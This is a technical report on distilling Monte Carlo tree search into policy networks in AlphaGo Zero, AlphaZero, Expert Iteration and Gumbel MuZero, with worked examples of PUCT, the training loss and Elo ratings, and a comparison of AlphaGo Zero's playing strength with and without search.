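# Distilling Monte Carlo tree search into policy networks: strength without search and what it implies about internal search

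## Background: policy networks, tree search and playing strength

Programs that play Go and chess at superhuman strength usually combine a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that uses those evaluations to examine possible continuations before choosing a move. In DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, the search also produces the outputs that the network learns to predict during training. Training one system to reproduce the outputs of a slower or stronger one is called distillation. Here, the slower system is a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) guided by the network. The trained network can then play without the search, using a single evaluation of each position. Its playing strength can be measured, but it is harder to determine whether it must carry out some search of its own, inside its layers, to play that well.

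### Game trees

In Go and chess, both players know the whole position and chance plays no part. The possible games from any position form a tree, with that position at the root and branches for each legal move and each reply, until every line ends in a finished game. Working backward from the ends determines whether a position is won, drawn or lost with best play. Perfect play therefore exists in principle, but the tree is too large to search in full. With $b$ legal moves per position and games $d$ moves long, it contains about $b^d$ lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go, which gives roughly $10^{123}$ lines for chess and $10^{360}$ for Go.

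Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), estimated that chess has $10^{120}$ variations and that a machine checking one per microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. He also considered a dictionary that lists every position with its correct move, which for chess would need about $10^{43}$ entries. For Go, MathWorld gives an upper bound of $3^{361}$, or about $1.74 \times 10^{172}$, arrangements of stones. Nobody can build such a dictionary, but a machine that read its moves from one would play perfectly without searching, so good play alone does not prove that a player searches.

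Shannon's practical proposal was an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position from visible features, such as 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook and small deductions for weak pawns. The simplest player using it tries each legal move, scores the resulting position and picks the best. With an exact function, this player would never make a mistake. The matchstick game Nim has one (write the pile sizes in binary and check whether every column holds an even number of ones), and a machine that played Nim perfectly already existed in 1950. Chess has no known exact function, and approximate ones can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. Halfway through an exchange of queens, a count of material shows White a queen ahead, although Black recaptures on the next move. Shannon's remedy was to play out specific variations until the position became quiet, and only then score it. The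 more an evaluation already accounts for the recapture, the less a program has to play it out, so evaluation and search can substitute for each other.

### Policy networks and value networks

Modern programs learn their evaluation function instead of using a handwritten one. A value network predicts the result of the game from a given position, and a policy network gives a probability for each legal move. Silver and colleagues explained in the original AlphaGo paper that the value network reduces the depth of the search tree by letting the search stop early, while the policy network reduces its breadth by letting the search ignore most moves.

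A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output, using numbers (parameters) that training sets. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which uses one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions. The board and its recent history pass through a shared trunk of 39 layers, or 79 in the larger version. Two more layers then produce 362 numbers, one for each point of the board and one for passing, and three others produce a single value between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win).

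A policy network without search passes every position through the same layers once, whether the position holds an obvious recapture or a fight across half the board. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps of calculation the network can do, while a tree search can spend longer on a hard position.

### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

MCTS grows a tree one simulation at a time. Each node is a position $s$ and each edge is a legal move $a$. AlphaGo Zero stores four numbers for each edge: the visit count $N(s,a)$, or how many simulations have passed through it; the total value $W(s,a)$ those simulations returned; the mean value $Q(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a)$; and the prior $P(s,a)$, the policy network's probability for the move.

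The first step is to *select*. A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the largest $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

$$U(s,a) = \frac{c_{\text{puct}}\,\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)} \times P(s,a).$$

This rule is a variant of PUCT. Here $N(s)$ is the sum of the visit counts of all legal moves in position $s$, so the square root grows with the number of simulations that have passed through $s$. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how much the search explores. $Q$ is higher for moves that have turned out well so far, while $U$ is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as the move accumulates visits.

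Suppose 16 simulations have passed through a position and the constant is 1.5, the value Braun (2026) chose for a chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 12 visits and a mean value of 0.1. Move B has a prior of 0.2, 3 visits and a mean value of 0.2. A's bonus is $1.5 \times 0.6 \times 4/13 \approx 0.28$, for a total of 0.38. B's bonus is $1.5 \times 0.2 \times 4/4 = 0.3$, for a total of 0.5. The next simulation therefore tries B, although the policy network gave A three times the prior.

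The walk ends at a leaf, a position that the search has not yet expanded. The program then *expands and evaluates* the leaf by running the network once, storing the policy output as priors on the new edges, and taking the value output $v$ as its estimate for the leaf. Older programs judged a leaf with a rollout, which plays quick moves to the end of the game. The 2016 AlphaGo averaged rollout results with the output of a value network, and AlphaGo Zero stopped using rollouts.

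Next the program *backs up* the result. For every edge on the path from leaf to root, it adds one to the visit count and $v$ to the total value, reversing the sign of $v$ at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. In Braun's example, the network may at first put most of its probability on a move that wins a pawn. Simulations then reach a dangerous reply, the move's mean value drops, and later simulations go to a safer alternative.

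When its budget of simulations runs out, the program *plays*. It chooses a move at the root position $s_0$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s_0) = \frac{N(s_0,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s_0,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it always picks the most visited one. These visit shares are also what AlphaGo Zero trains its policy output to match.

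A simulation normally requires one network evaluation. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. A longer search can still find moves that searches of this size miss. In Braun's chess program, a 600-simulation search chose the same move as a 10,000-simulation search with the same network in only 72.4% of positions.

### Elo ratings and their limits

Most measurements of playing strength use the Elo scale. If one player's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, the scale predicts an expected score, counting a draw as half a point, of

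$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

A gap of 100 points gives 0.64 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. A gap of 2,000 gives 0.99999, or about one point dropped in 100,000 games. (Silver and colleagues print the formula in the AlphaGo Zero paper with $e$ in place of 10, but they also equate 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and only base 10 gives that.)

Measuring a gap of 2,000 rating points directly would take some 100,000 games, so researchers estimate it from matches against opponents of intermediate strength. This method assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. Strength is not always transitive. Three players who beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, would all get the same rating even though every result between them was certain. Braun's tests show a milder departure from transitivity. With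 100 simulations per move, the program rated 2,328 in a match against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, when Stockfish could examine 5,000 positions per move, and 2,456 when it could examine 10,000. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The program was the same in both matches, so roughly 128 points came from the choice of opponent.

The pool of opponents can matter much more than that. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered one chess network on the website Lichess, where it reached a rating of 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against other programs. They offer three possible explanations but don't establish which is right. Humans may resign lost games that the network might have failed to finish off, the two pools may drift apart because they rarely meet, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes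 more severely. Games among versions of a single program also distort ratings, so the AlphaGo Zero team included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals in its calculation to avoid unrealistically high ratings. Ratings can be compared fairly safely within one tournament, but mostly not across tournaments.

### Playing with and without search

A raw network evaluates the position once, without a search tree, and plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. The policy network of the 2016 AlphaGo fits this definition except that, in tests, it sampled its moves according to their probabilities. This report treats it as a raw network because it still used only one evaluation per move. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

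One-ply value lookup is Shannon's simplest player with a learned evaluation (a ply is one move by one side). The program evaluates every legal move and plays the best, which takes around 30 evaluations per move in chess. Ruoss and colleagues call such players searchless. The players do not search sequences of moves, but unlike a raw network, they compare the outcomes of all the options one step ahead. In one of the group's designs, program code makes each move on the board and the network evaluates the resulting position. In their main design, the network receives the current position and a candidate move, so nothing computes the next position explicitly. This design still counts as one-ply lookup because the program runs the network once for every legal move. When the top five moves all score above a 99% chance of winning, the program uses Stockfish, which does search, to choose among them.

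In external search, as in AlphaGo Zero, ordinary program code calls the network many times and stores the search tree. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, used a model that predicts the next position and the legal moves, so the search does not need the usual copy of the game's rules. The search is still external because code outside the model stores the tree.

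In the same paper, Schultz and colleagues also trained a model to write out a search tree as text, with positions, values and final choice, in a single call. They call this internal search, and it is internal in the sense that no outside program directs it. But a language model runs through all its layers again for each piece of text it produces, and later runs can use what earlier runs wrote. Internal search in the stricter sense takes place within a single run, in which the network generates candidate continuations, evaluates them and chooses by the result, without writing intermediate text.

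Look-ahead is a weaker condition than internal search. A network looks ahead if it represents likely future moves internally and uses them to choose the present one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn must take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead would have some representation of the rook move while choosing the knight move. A network could also find the sacrifice by recognising a pattern of pieces around the king, without representing the rook move, and an observer could not tell the two apart from their moves alone. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style, considers several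 alternative lines in some positions. This is close to internal search, but the definition of internal search also requires that the network evaluate the alternatives and choose by the result.

### Amortization

Tree search repeats its calculation for every new position and discards most of it afterwards. The alternative, called amortization, is to fit a function once, over many positions, that maps a position directly to an answer. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces the name to the ordinary sense of spreading out a cost. Suppose training takes $T$ units of compute, one search takes $C$ and one network evaluation takes $c$. Over $n$ positions the network uses $T + nc$ and the search uses $nC$, so the network uses less compute once $n$ exceeds $T/(C - c)$.

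Each use of a fitted function can save a great deal of computation. In Amos's example, which comes from a network that learns compressed descriptions of images, the function takes 0.4 milliseconds on a batch of problems that an optimizer needs 8 seconds to solve equally well. In Go, a single evaluation by the 2016 AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging the results of many games played out by the strong policy network, and it used 15,000 times less computation. To get this saving, DeepMind first had to train the value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

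Amos distinguishes fully amortized models, which produce an answer without using the original problem again, from semi-amortized models, which keep using it as they refine the answer. By analogy, a network used without search is fully amortized, and a network used inside a tree search is semi-amortized.

The cost formula assumes that both methods give equally good answers, and in games they generally do not. Braun estimates that training the chess program took 100 billion simulations, enough to search 100 million moves directly at 1,000 simulations each. The resulting network rated about 1,660 to 1,720 on Braun's scale when it played alone, and 2,820 to 2,930 with 1,000 simulations per move. Amos writes that a trained network works best where the solution is predictable from the problem, and that the method usually assumes small changes in the problem make small changes in the solution. This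 may explain part of the gap, because chess often breaks that assumption. For example, moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder.

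## AlphaGo Zero: how search results become training targets

AlphaGo Zero produces its training data by playing against itself. Its network learns to predict each move's share of the visits in a search and the winner of each game. The idea of learning from search results is much older, and experiments with Atari games and Hex had already tested parts of the method.

### Learning from search before AlphaGo Zero

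Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, saved positions with the scores its search had computed for them. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the saved score instead of its evaluation function. If the old score came from looking three moves ahead, a new three-move search that ended there in effect looked six moves ahead. A saved score helps only when the same position comes up again, so Samuel also had the program learn from its searches in a way that applies to new positions. It adjusted the weights in its evaluation function to move its immediate score for a position toward the score from search. AlphaGo Zero's training works in a similar way, with a neural network in place of Samuel's evaluation function.

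Guo, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, trained networks on tree searches in seven video games. The searches used UCT, a form of MCTS without a neural network. For most games, UCT simulated 10,000 continuations in the game's emulator before each action, each to a depth of 300 steps. This took seconds per action, too slow for live play, while a trained network needed about a ten-thousandth of a second. The researchers used UCT to play each game 800 times and trained a network to predict the chosen action from the last four screen images. In most games this worked better than training a network to predict the value the search assigned to each action.

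A network trained this way learns only from situations that the search reaches. When the network plays by itself, its mistakes lead to situations missing from the training data. Guo and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the search played only the first 200 runs. After that, the partly trained network chose the actions, and the search labeled each step with the action it would have chosen. In the submarine game Seaquest, this raised the network's score from 2,273 to 2,701. The search scored 3,257, and DQN, the best real-time player of the day, which learned without search, scored 1,705. The networks beat DQN in six of the seven games but scored below the search in all seven.

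The networks also learned the search's faults. Seaquest gives a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but this takes longer than the search could look ahead. The search therefore did not choose moves to earn this reward, and neither did the network. More training on the same search would not have fixed this. As Silver and colleagues point out in the AlphaGo Zero paper, Guo's search stayed fixed and never used the networks trained on it.

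### Expert Iteration in Hex

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) use the trained network to guide further search. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice plays games to generate positions, and the expert searches them. A new apprentice then trains on the search results and guides the expert in the next round. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero.

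Anthony and colleagues named the method Expert Iteration and tested it on 9×9 Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells, one trying to connect the top and bottom edges and the other the left and right. The first expert was MCTS with random rollouts, no network and 10,000 simulations per move.

Anthony and colleagues trained two networks on 100,000 of the expert's searches, one to predict the chosen move and the other to predict each move's share of the simulations. The networks missed the expert's chosen move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger. They attribute the difference to close decisions. If the expert splits its simulations 52 to 48 between two good moves, a loss based on the chosen move penalizes predicting the second move as much as predicting a blunder, while a loss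 based on visit shares hardly penalizes it. The network trained on visit shares can therefore trade accuracy in such positions for accuracy where the choice matters.

Training on another 300,000 positions from the apprentice's own games added 120 Elo. The resulting network, using one evaluation per move, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search that had generated its training targets. That search was fairly weak because it evaluated positions by random play. Still, the result shows that a network can be as strong as a search, though it probably often chooses different moves.

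Next, the researchers added a bonus to the search for moves that the network favored. With the same number of simulations, the guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Running the network halved the search speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations gave it only a 56% win rate, so the network's benefit far outweighed the lost speed.

The researchers then compared further rounds of Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, which uses no search and makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Both methods started from the same network. Expert Iteration learned faster and reached stronger play, with little variation between runs. Later apprentices, which played without search, rated well above experts from earlier in training, which played with it. After the researchers added a value output, the final search player won 75.3% of games against the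 champion program MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. They could not test it against MoHex 2.0, which was about 250 Elo stronger than version 1.0 on an 11×11 board.

### The self-play loop

Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much training computation as the Hex experiments. Silver and colleagues began with random parameters and ran self-play, training and evaluation in parallel.

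In self-play, the best network so far plays both sides of 25,000 games per iteration, with 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position, the program stores a record $(s, \pi, z)$, where $s$ is the position with its recent history, $\pi$ is the distribution of simulations over the 362 possible moves, and $z$ is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program adds $z$ when the game ends.

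The record omits the search tree, so it does not show which continuations the search examined or why one move received more simulations than another. If predicting $\pi$ requires some calculation about future moves, the network has to learn to do that calculation in its own layers.

The training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games, including rotated and reflected copies, since Go's rules are the same in every orientation. After every 1,000 batches, it saves a copy of the network. The evaluation process then plays this copy against the current best network for 400 games, and the copy takes over self-play if it wins more than 55%. Between equal players, chance alone moves the score of a 400-game match by about 2.5 percentage points (one standard deviation), so a copy that is no stronger than the current best network rarely passes. The first full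 run took three days and used 4.9 million self-play games and 700,000 training batches. A larger network later trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

The program samples its first 30 moves at a temperature of 1, because many self-play games would be nearly identical if it always played its most visited move. After that it does play the most visited move, presumably so that random errors late in the game do not decide the result. The paper uses the same symbol, $\pi$, for the distribution the program plays from and the one it stores, so on a literal reading each target after move 30 would put all its probability on a single move. Anthony and colleagues train on plain visit shares throughout, and AlphaZero's target is usually described the same way.

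Temperature varies the moves that the program plays, but it cannot help a move that the search never examines. The program therefore adds noise to the network's probabilities $p_a$ at the root of each search:

$$P(s_0,a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a.$$

The numbers $\eta_a$ add up to 1 and are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which usually puts nearly all the weight on a few moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the move receives 0.4 of the noise. Its prior rises to about 0.10, which makes its exploration bonus a hundred times larger. If the move turns out well, it collects visits, and the network learns to give it a higher probability in similar positions.

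### The loss and one update by hand

For each stored position, the network outputs move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ compares the predicted result $v$ with the actual result $z$. A single result is a noisy estimate of a position's value, because the eventual winner may have been losing at that point. Over many similar positions, however, the squared error is smallest when $v$ equals the average result. Both players search during these games, so $v$ learns to predict how a game would end between players that search, not between two raw networks.

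The term $-\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$. It is large when the network gives a low probability to a move that the search visited often. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by $c = 10^{-4}$. It discourages large parameters and so reduces overfitting.

One network outputs both the policy and the value, so the errors in both are used to train the same layers. In a comparison on a fixed set of games, Silver and colleagues found that combining the policy and value networks made move predictions slightly less accurate but improved value predictions. Combining them also increased the program's playing strength with search by around 600 Elo.

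Consider a position with only three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities $p = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10)$. The search finds that B is better than the network expected, and the visit shares come out as $\pi = (0.20, 0.75, 0.05)$. The cross-entropy is

$$-(0.20\log 0.60 + 0.75\log 0.30 + 0.05\log 0.10) \approx 0.10 + 0.90 + 0.12 = 1.12.$$

Even a perfect prediction would not bring this cross-entropy to zero, because the target is spread over three moves. The target's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, is 0.69. The remaining 0.43 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target to the network's output, which is the only part that training can remove.

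The network computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, an operation known as softmax. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits is simply

$$p - \pi = (0.40, -0.45, 0.05).$$

Training moves against the gradient, so A's logit falls, B's rises and C's falls slightly. A single step of size 1 taken directly on the logits would change the probabilities to about (0.42, 0.49, 0.10), making B the most probable move, and cut the KL divergence from 0.43 to 0.15. Actual training changes the parameters instead, in much smaller steps. All positions share these parameters, so each step also changes the network's output for other positions. This lets the network generalize, but fitting one position can also make its output for another worse.

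If the target were only the chosen move, $(0, 1, 0)$, the gradient would be $(0.60, -0.70, 0.10)$. Training would push A's probability toward zero, even though A received a fifth of the search's simulations. If the network predicted a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win, the value term would be $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$, and training would raise $v$.

### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which keeps this loss but removes several features specific to Go. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) allow draws, so $z$ can also be 0 and the value output predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning. Pawns move in only one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero does not use rotated or reflected positions, even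 in Go. It also drops the evaluation matches and always uses the latest parameters for self-play.

Each search in training uses 800 simulations instead of 1,600. The search settings are the same for all three games except for the noise. Its Dirichlet parameter is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A game with more legal moves gets a smaller parameter, which concentrates the noise on a smaller fraction of those moves.

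Producing the targets took most of AlphaZero's hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips built for neural networks, to play the games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train on them. In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million games. In Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that the method still worked without the evaluation matches and the symmetries, but not that removing them helped, because AlphaZero had also trained on 21 million games, over four times as many as its opponent.

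### Why repetition improves play, and when it stops

Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, a method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good each position is under the current way of playing. Policy improvement uses these estimates to choose better moves. In AlphaGo Zero, search improves the policy, and the results of games played with search provide the evaluation. Training then fits the network to both the improved policy and the game results.

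In the three-move example, suppose the search gives A, B and C mean values of 0.103, 0.200 and 0.140. Choosing moves by the network's original probabilities would give an average value of 0.136, and choosing them by visit shares would give 0.178. If the network learns the visit shares, the next search in a similar position starts with the highest probability on B and can use more of its simulations on the replies to B.

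Repeating search and training can also teach the network about consequences beyond the reach of any single search. Early searches are most reliable near the end of a game, because the rules determine the result of a finished game. Once the value network has learned to evaluate those positions, later searches can stop there, still get a good estimate, and so evaluate slightly earlier positions correctly. The network then learns these too. Samuel's saved scores extended his search in the same way, but a network can also apply what it has learned to similar positions.

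Policy iteration never lowers the value of a position, and stops only when play is optimal, if values are exact and only one player changes strategy. AlphaGo Zero has no such guarantee because its values are estimates, its opponent changes along with it, and its network only approximates the search results. Silver and colleagues still saw smooth progress, without the cycles and forgetting that earlier self-play work had led researchers to expect.

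According to Anthony and colleagues, the rate of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice and how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. The loop can therefore stall in two ways. First, the search may no longer change the network's policy, in which case the target equals the prediction and the policy gradient is zero. Even then, a longer search might find a better move. Second, the search may keep finding improvements that the network cannot fit, because it has too few layers or parameters, or because changes that help in some positions do harm in others.

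After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's raw network was still much weaker than its search player, so search could still improve on the network's moves. A longer run or a larger network may or may not have closed the gap. Some targets also seem harder to learn than others. Ladders, forced sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A ladder is simple to play out one move at a time but probably much harder to recognize in a single evaluation.

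### Visit counts as the solution of an optimization problem

The visit counts come from a selection rule that DeepMind designed by hand, so it is not obvious why they should make good targets. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the visit counts approximate the solution to an optimization problem, which is to find a policy that favors high-value moves while staying close to the network's prior.

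Let $q(a)$ be the search's mean value for move $a$, $n(a)$ its visit count, $N$ the total number of visits and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. Grill and colleagues add one visit to each move to avoid dividing by zero, so the visit share becomes $\hat\pi(a) = (1+n(a))/(|A|+N)$. The score that the search uses to select a move can then be written as

$$q(a) + \lambda_N\frac{p(a)}{\hat\pi(a)}, \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c_{\text{puct}}\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}.$$

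Each simulation raises the visit share of the highest-scoring move and so reduces its bonus. If the values stay fixed, the scores gradually become equal. Setting them all to a common number $\alpha$ and solving for the visit share gives

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,p(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This $\bar\pi$ is the exact solution of

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \Big[\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\Big],$$

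where $y$ ranges over all possible policies. The sum rewards high values, and the KL term penalizes distance from the prior. Such a penalty is a regularizer, and $\lambda_N$ sets its strength. As simulations accumulate, $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the solution depends more on the search's values and less on the network's first guess.

The three-move example fits this formula. With values of (0.103, 0.200, 0.140), 1,600 simulations and $c_{\text{puct}} = 1.5$, $\lambda_N$ is 0.037 and $\alpha$ is 0.215, and the solution is the target used above, (0.20, 0.75, 0.05). Keeping the prior and the values fixed and changing only the number of simulations gives:

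| Simulations | $\lambda_N$ | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | – | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 0.037 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

After 16 simulations the target still gives A a higher probability than B, although B already has the higher value. The table holds the values fixed to isolate the effect of the regularizer, but in a real search they would change too. The longer the search, the more the target differs from the network's current policy.

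The formula also shows that search leaves the policy unchanged exactly when $\alpha - q(a)$ is the same for every move with a positive prior probability, which means that the search gives all these moves the same value. This also holds when the network has put all its probability on one move, even a bad one, because a move with zero prior gets no exploration bonus. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but it can come close enough that a search of 1,600 simulations never tries the move, which is why the noise at the root matters.

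### Why few simulations make poor targets

Visit counts only approximate $\bar\pi$. If $\bar\pi$ stayed fixed during the search, the error for any one move would be at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. With three possible moves and 1,600 simulations, this bound is about 0.001. With the 362 moves of Go, it is 0.18 for 1,600 simulations and a nearly useless 0.96 for 16.

Grill and colleagues give three reasons why visit counts make poor training targets when the search has few simulations. First, the counts are slow to reflect new information. If the first 45 of 50 simulations go to one move and a later one shows that another move wins, the winning move can receive at most a tenth of the visits. Second, the counts are coarse. With five simulations, each move's target probability must be a multiple of one fifth. Third, a move that the search never tries gets a target probability of zero, however good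 it is, and the selection rule may need many simulations before it tries a move with a low prior probability.

They tested the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the version using $\bar\pi$ learned faster and scored much higher than ordinary MuZero at five simulations per step. The two reached similar scores from about 24 simulations. At five simulations, most of the gain came from using $\bar\pi$ as the training target, and at 50 simulations changing the target made no noticeable difference. The theory predicts this pattern if the problem lies in the coarse counts and not in the values the search computes.

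If visit counts solve a policy optimization problem, other ways of solving it might replace tree search during training. In *Muesli*, Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) combined regularized policy optimization with a learned model. Their agent chose actions directly from the policy network and matched MuZero's results on Atari without deep search. This result may not carry over to Go or chess, where a single reply can overturn the assessment of a move.

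### Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show that search can make a policy worse. Three moves have values of (0, 0, 1), and the network gives them probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Sampling a move from the network earns 0.2 on average. If a program uses two simulations to try the two most probable moves and then plays the better one, it never examines the third move and always earns 0. AlphaZero's root noise sometimes makes the search try a neglected move, but it can also make a good prior worse, so it does not guarantee an improvement.

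Their remedy is to choose at random which moves to examine, in a way that respects the prior. The program draws a random number $g(a)$ for each move from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the move's logit. The move with the highest sum is then a random sample from the network's policy, and the $n$ moves with the highest sums are $n$ different samples. The program examines these moves and plays the one with the highest

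$$g(a) + \text{logit}(a) + \sigma(q(a)),$$

where $\sigma$ is any increasing function. Without $\sigma(q(a))$, this would be the move sampled from the network. Adding the term can change the choice only if the new move's value is higher, because the new move had a lower sum before. The result therefore cannot be worse on average than the network's own policy, provided that the values are correct. In the example, two simulations include the third move 49% of the time, so the expected result is at least 0.2 and can reach 0.49 if $\sigma$ gives enough weight to the values.

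With more simulations, the program also has to decide how to divide them. AlphaZero's selection rule derives from a method designed to do well on every trial, but at the root only the final choice matters. Danihelka and colleagues instead use Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 candidate moves, it divides about 50 simulations equally among all 16, drops the worse half, divides another 50 among the remaining eight, and continues until it has chosen between the last two.

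Danihelka and colleagues also replace the visit-count target. Moves that the search examined keep their values, and every unexamined move receives an estimate of the policy's average value, $\sum_a p(a)q(a)$. The target is the softmax of the logits plus $\sigma$ of these completed values. Suppose the search in the three-move example examines the first and third moves, and $\sigma$ doubles the value. Visit shares would give a target of (0.50, 0, 0.50), which trains the network never to play the second move even though the search didn't examine it. The new target is (0.21, 0.18, 0.61). The second move loses some probability because the third gains so much, but it remains possible. In Go, they multiply the value by 50 plus the largest visit count, so differences in value affect the target far more than in this example, and the effect grows with longer searches.

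The resulting programs are Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In the evaluation games, all players used 800 simulations per move, so their ratings measure how well the networks guide a search, not how well they play without one. In larger experiments with 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero on the full 19×19 board, and Gumbel AlphaZero matched AlphaZero in chess.

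## AlphaGo Zero and MuZero with the search switched off

Silver and colleagues made the first well-known measurement of how much strength AlphaGo Zero loses without its search. They used the larger network, which has 40 residual blocks (pairs of layers that add their input back to their output) and was trained for 40 days. They entered it in a tournament twice, once with the usual tree search at five seconds per move and once as the raw network, without search. Both versions played against three other versions of AlphaGo and the older programs Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo.

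### The two ratings

AlphaGo Fan, the program from the 2016 paper, beat the European champion Fan Hui. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo Master has the same architecture and training method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

| Player | Search | Hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
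| AlphaGo Zero | 5 seconds per move | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 5 seconds per move | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 5 seconds per move | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 5 seconds per move | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | None | – | 3,055 |

With one evaluation per move, the raw network came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors with older networks. It was 2,130 points weaker than the same network with search. At the speed of the three-day program, a search could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds, though the 40-block network was probably slower.

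The 2,130-point gap includes the effect of losing the value output as well as the tree search. A raw network plays from its policy output alone, so it does not use its estimate of who is winning. A one-ply value lookup would have used that estimate without a deeper tree, but the tournament did not include one.

On the Elo formula, the raw network's expected score against the full program is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{2130/400}} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-6},$$

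or about five points in a million games. The number depends on a chain of smaller gaps: 89 points from the raw network to AlphaGo Fan, 595 from there to AlphaGo Lee, 1,119 to AlphaGo Master and 327 to AlphaGo Zero. Even the 1,119-point link is hard to measure, because the weaker player should score only about one point in 630 games.

A match between players that far apart will usually end in a clean sweep, which gives a lower limit for the rating gap but not its size. For example, the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. That result would be unlikely if the gap were below about 600 points, but could easily happen at 900 or 1,500. The rating then depends partly on the statistical assumptions in the rating program.

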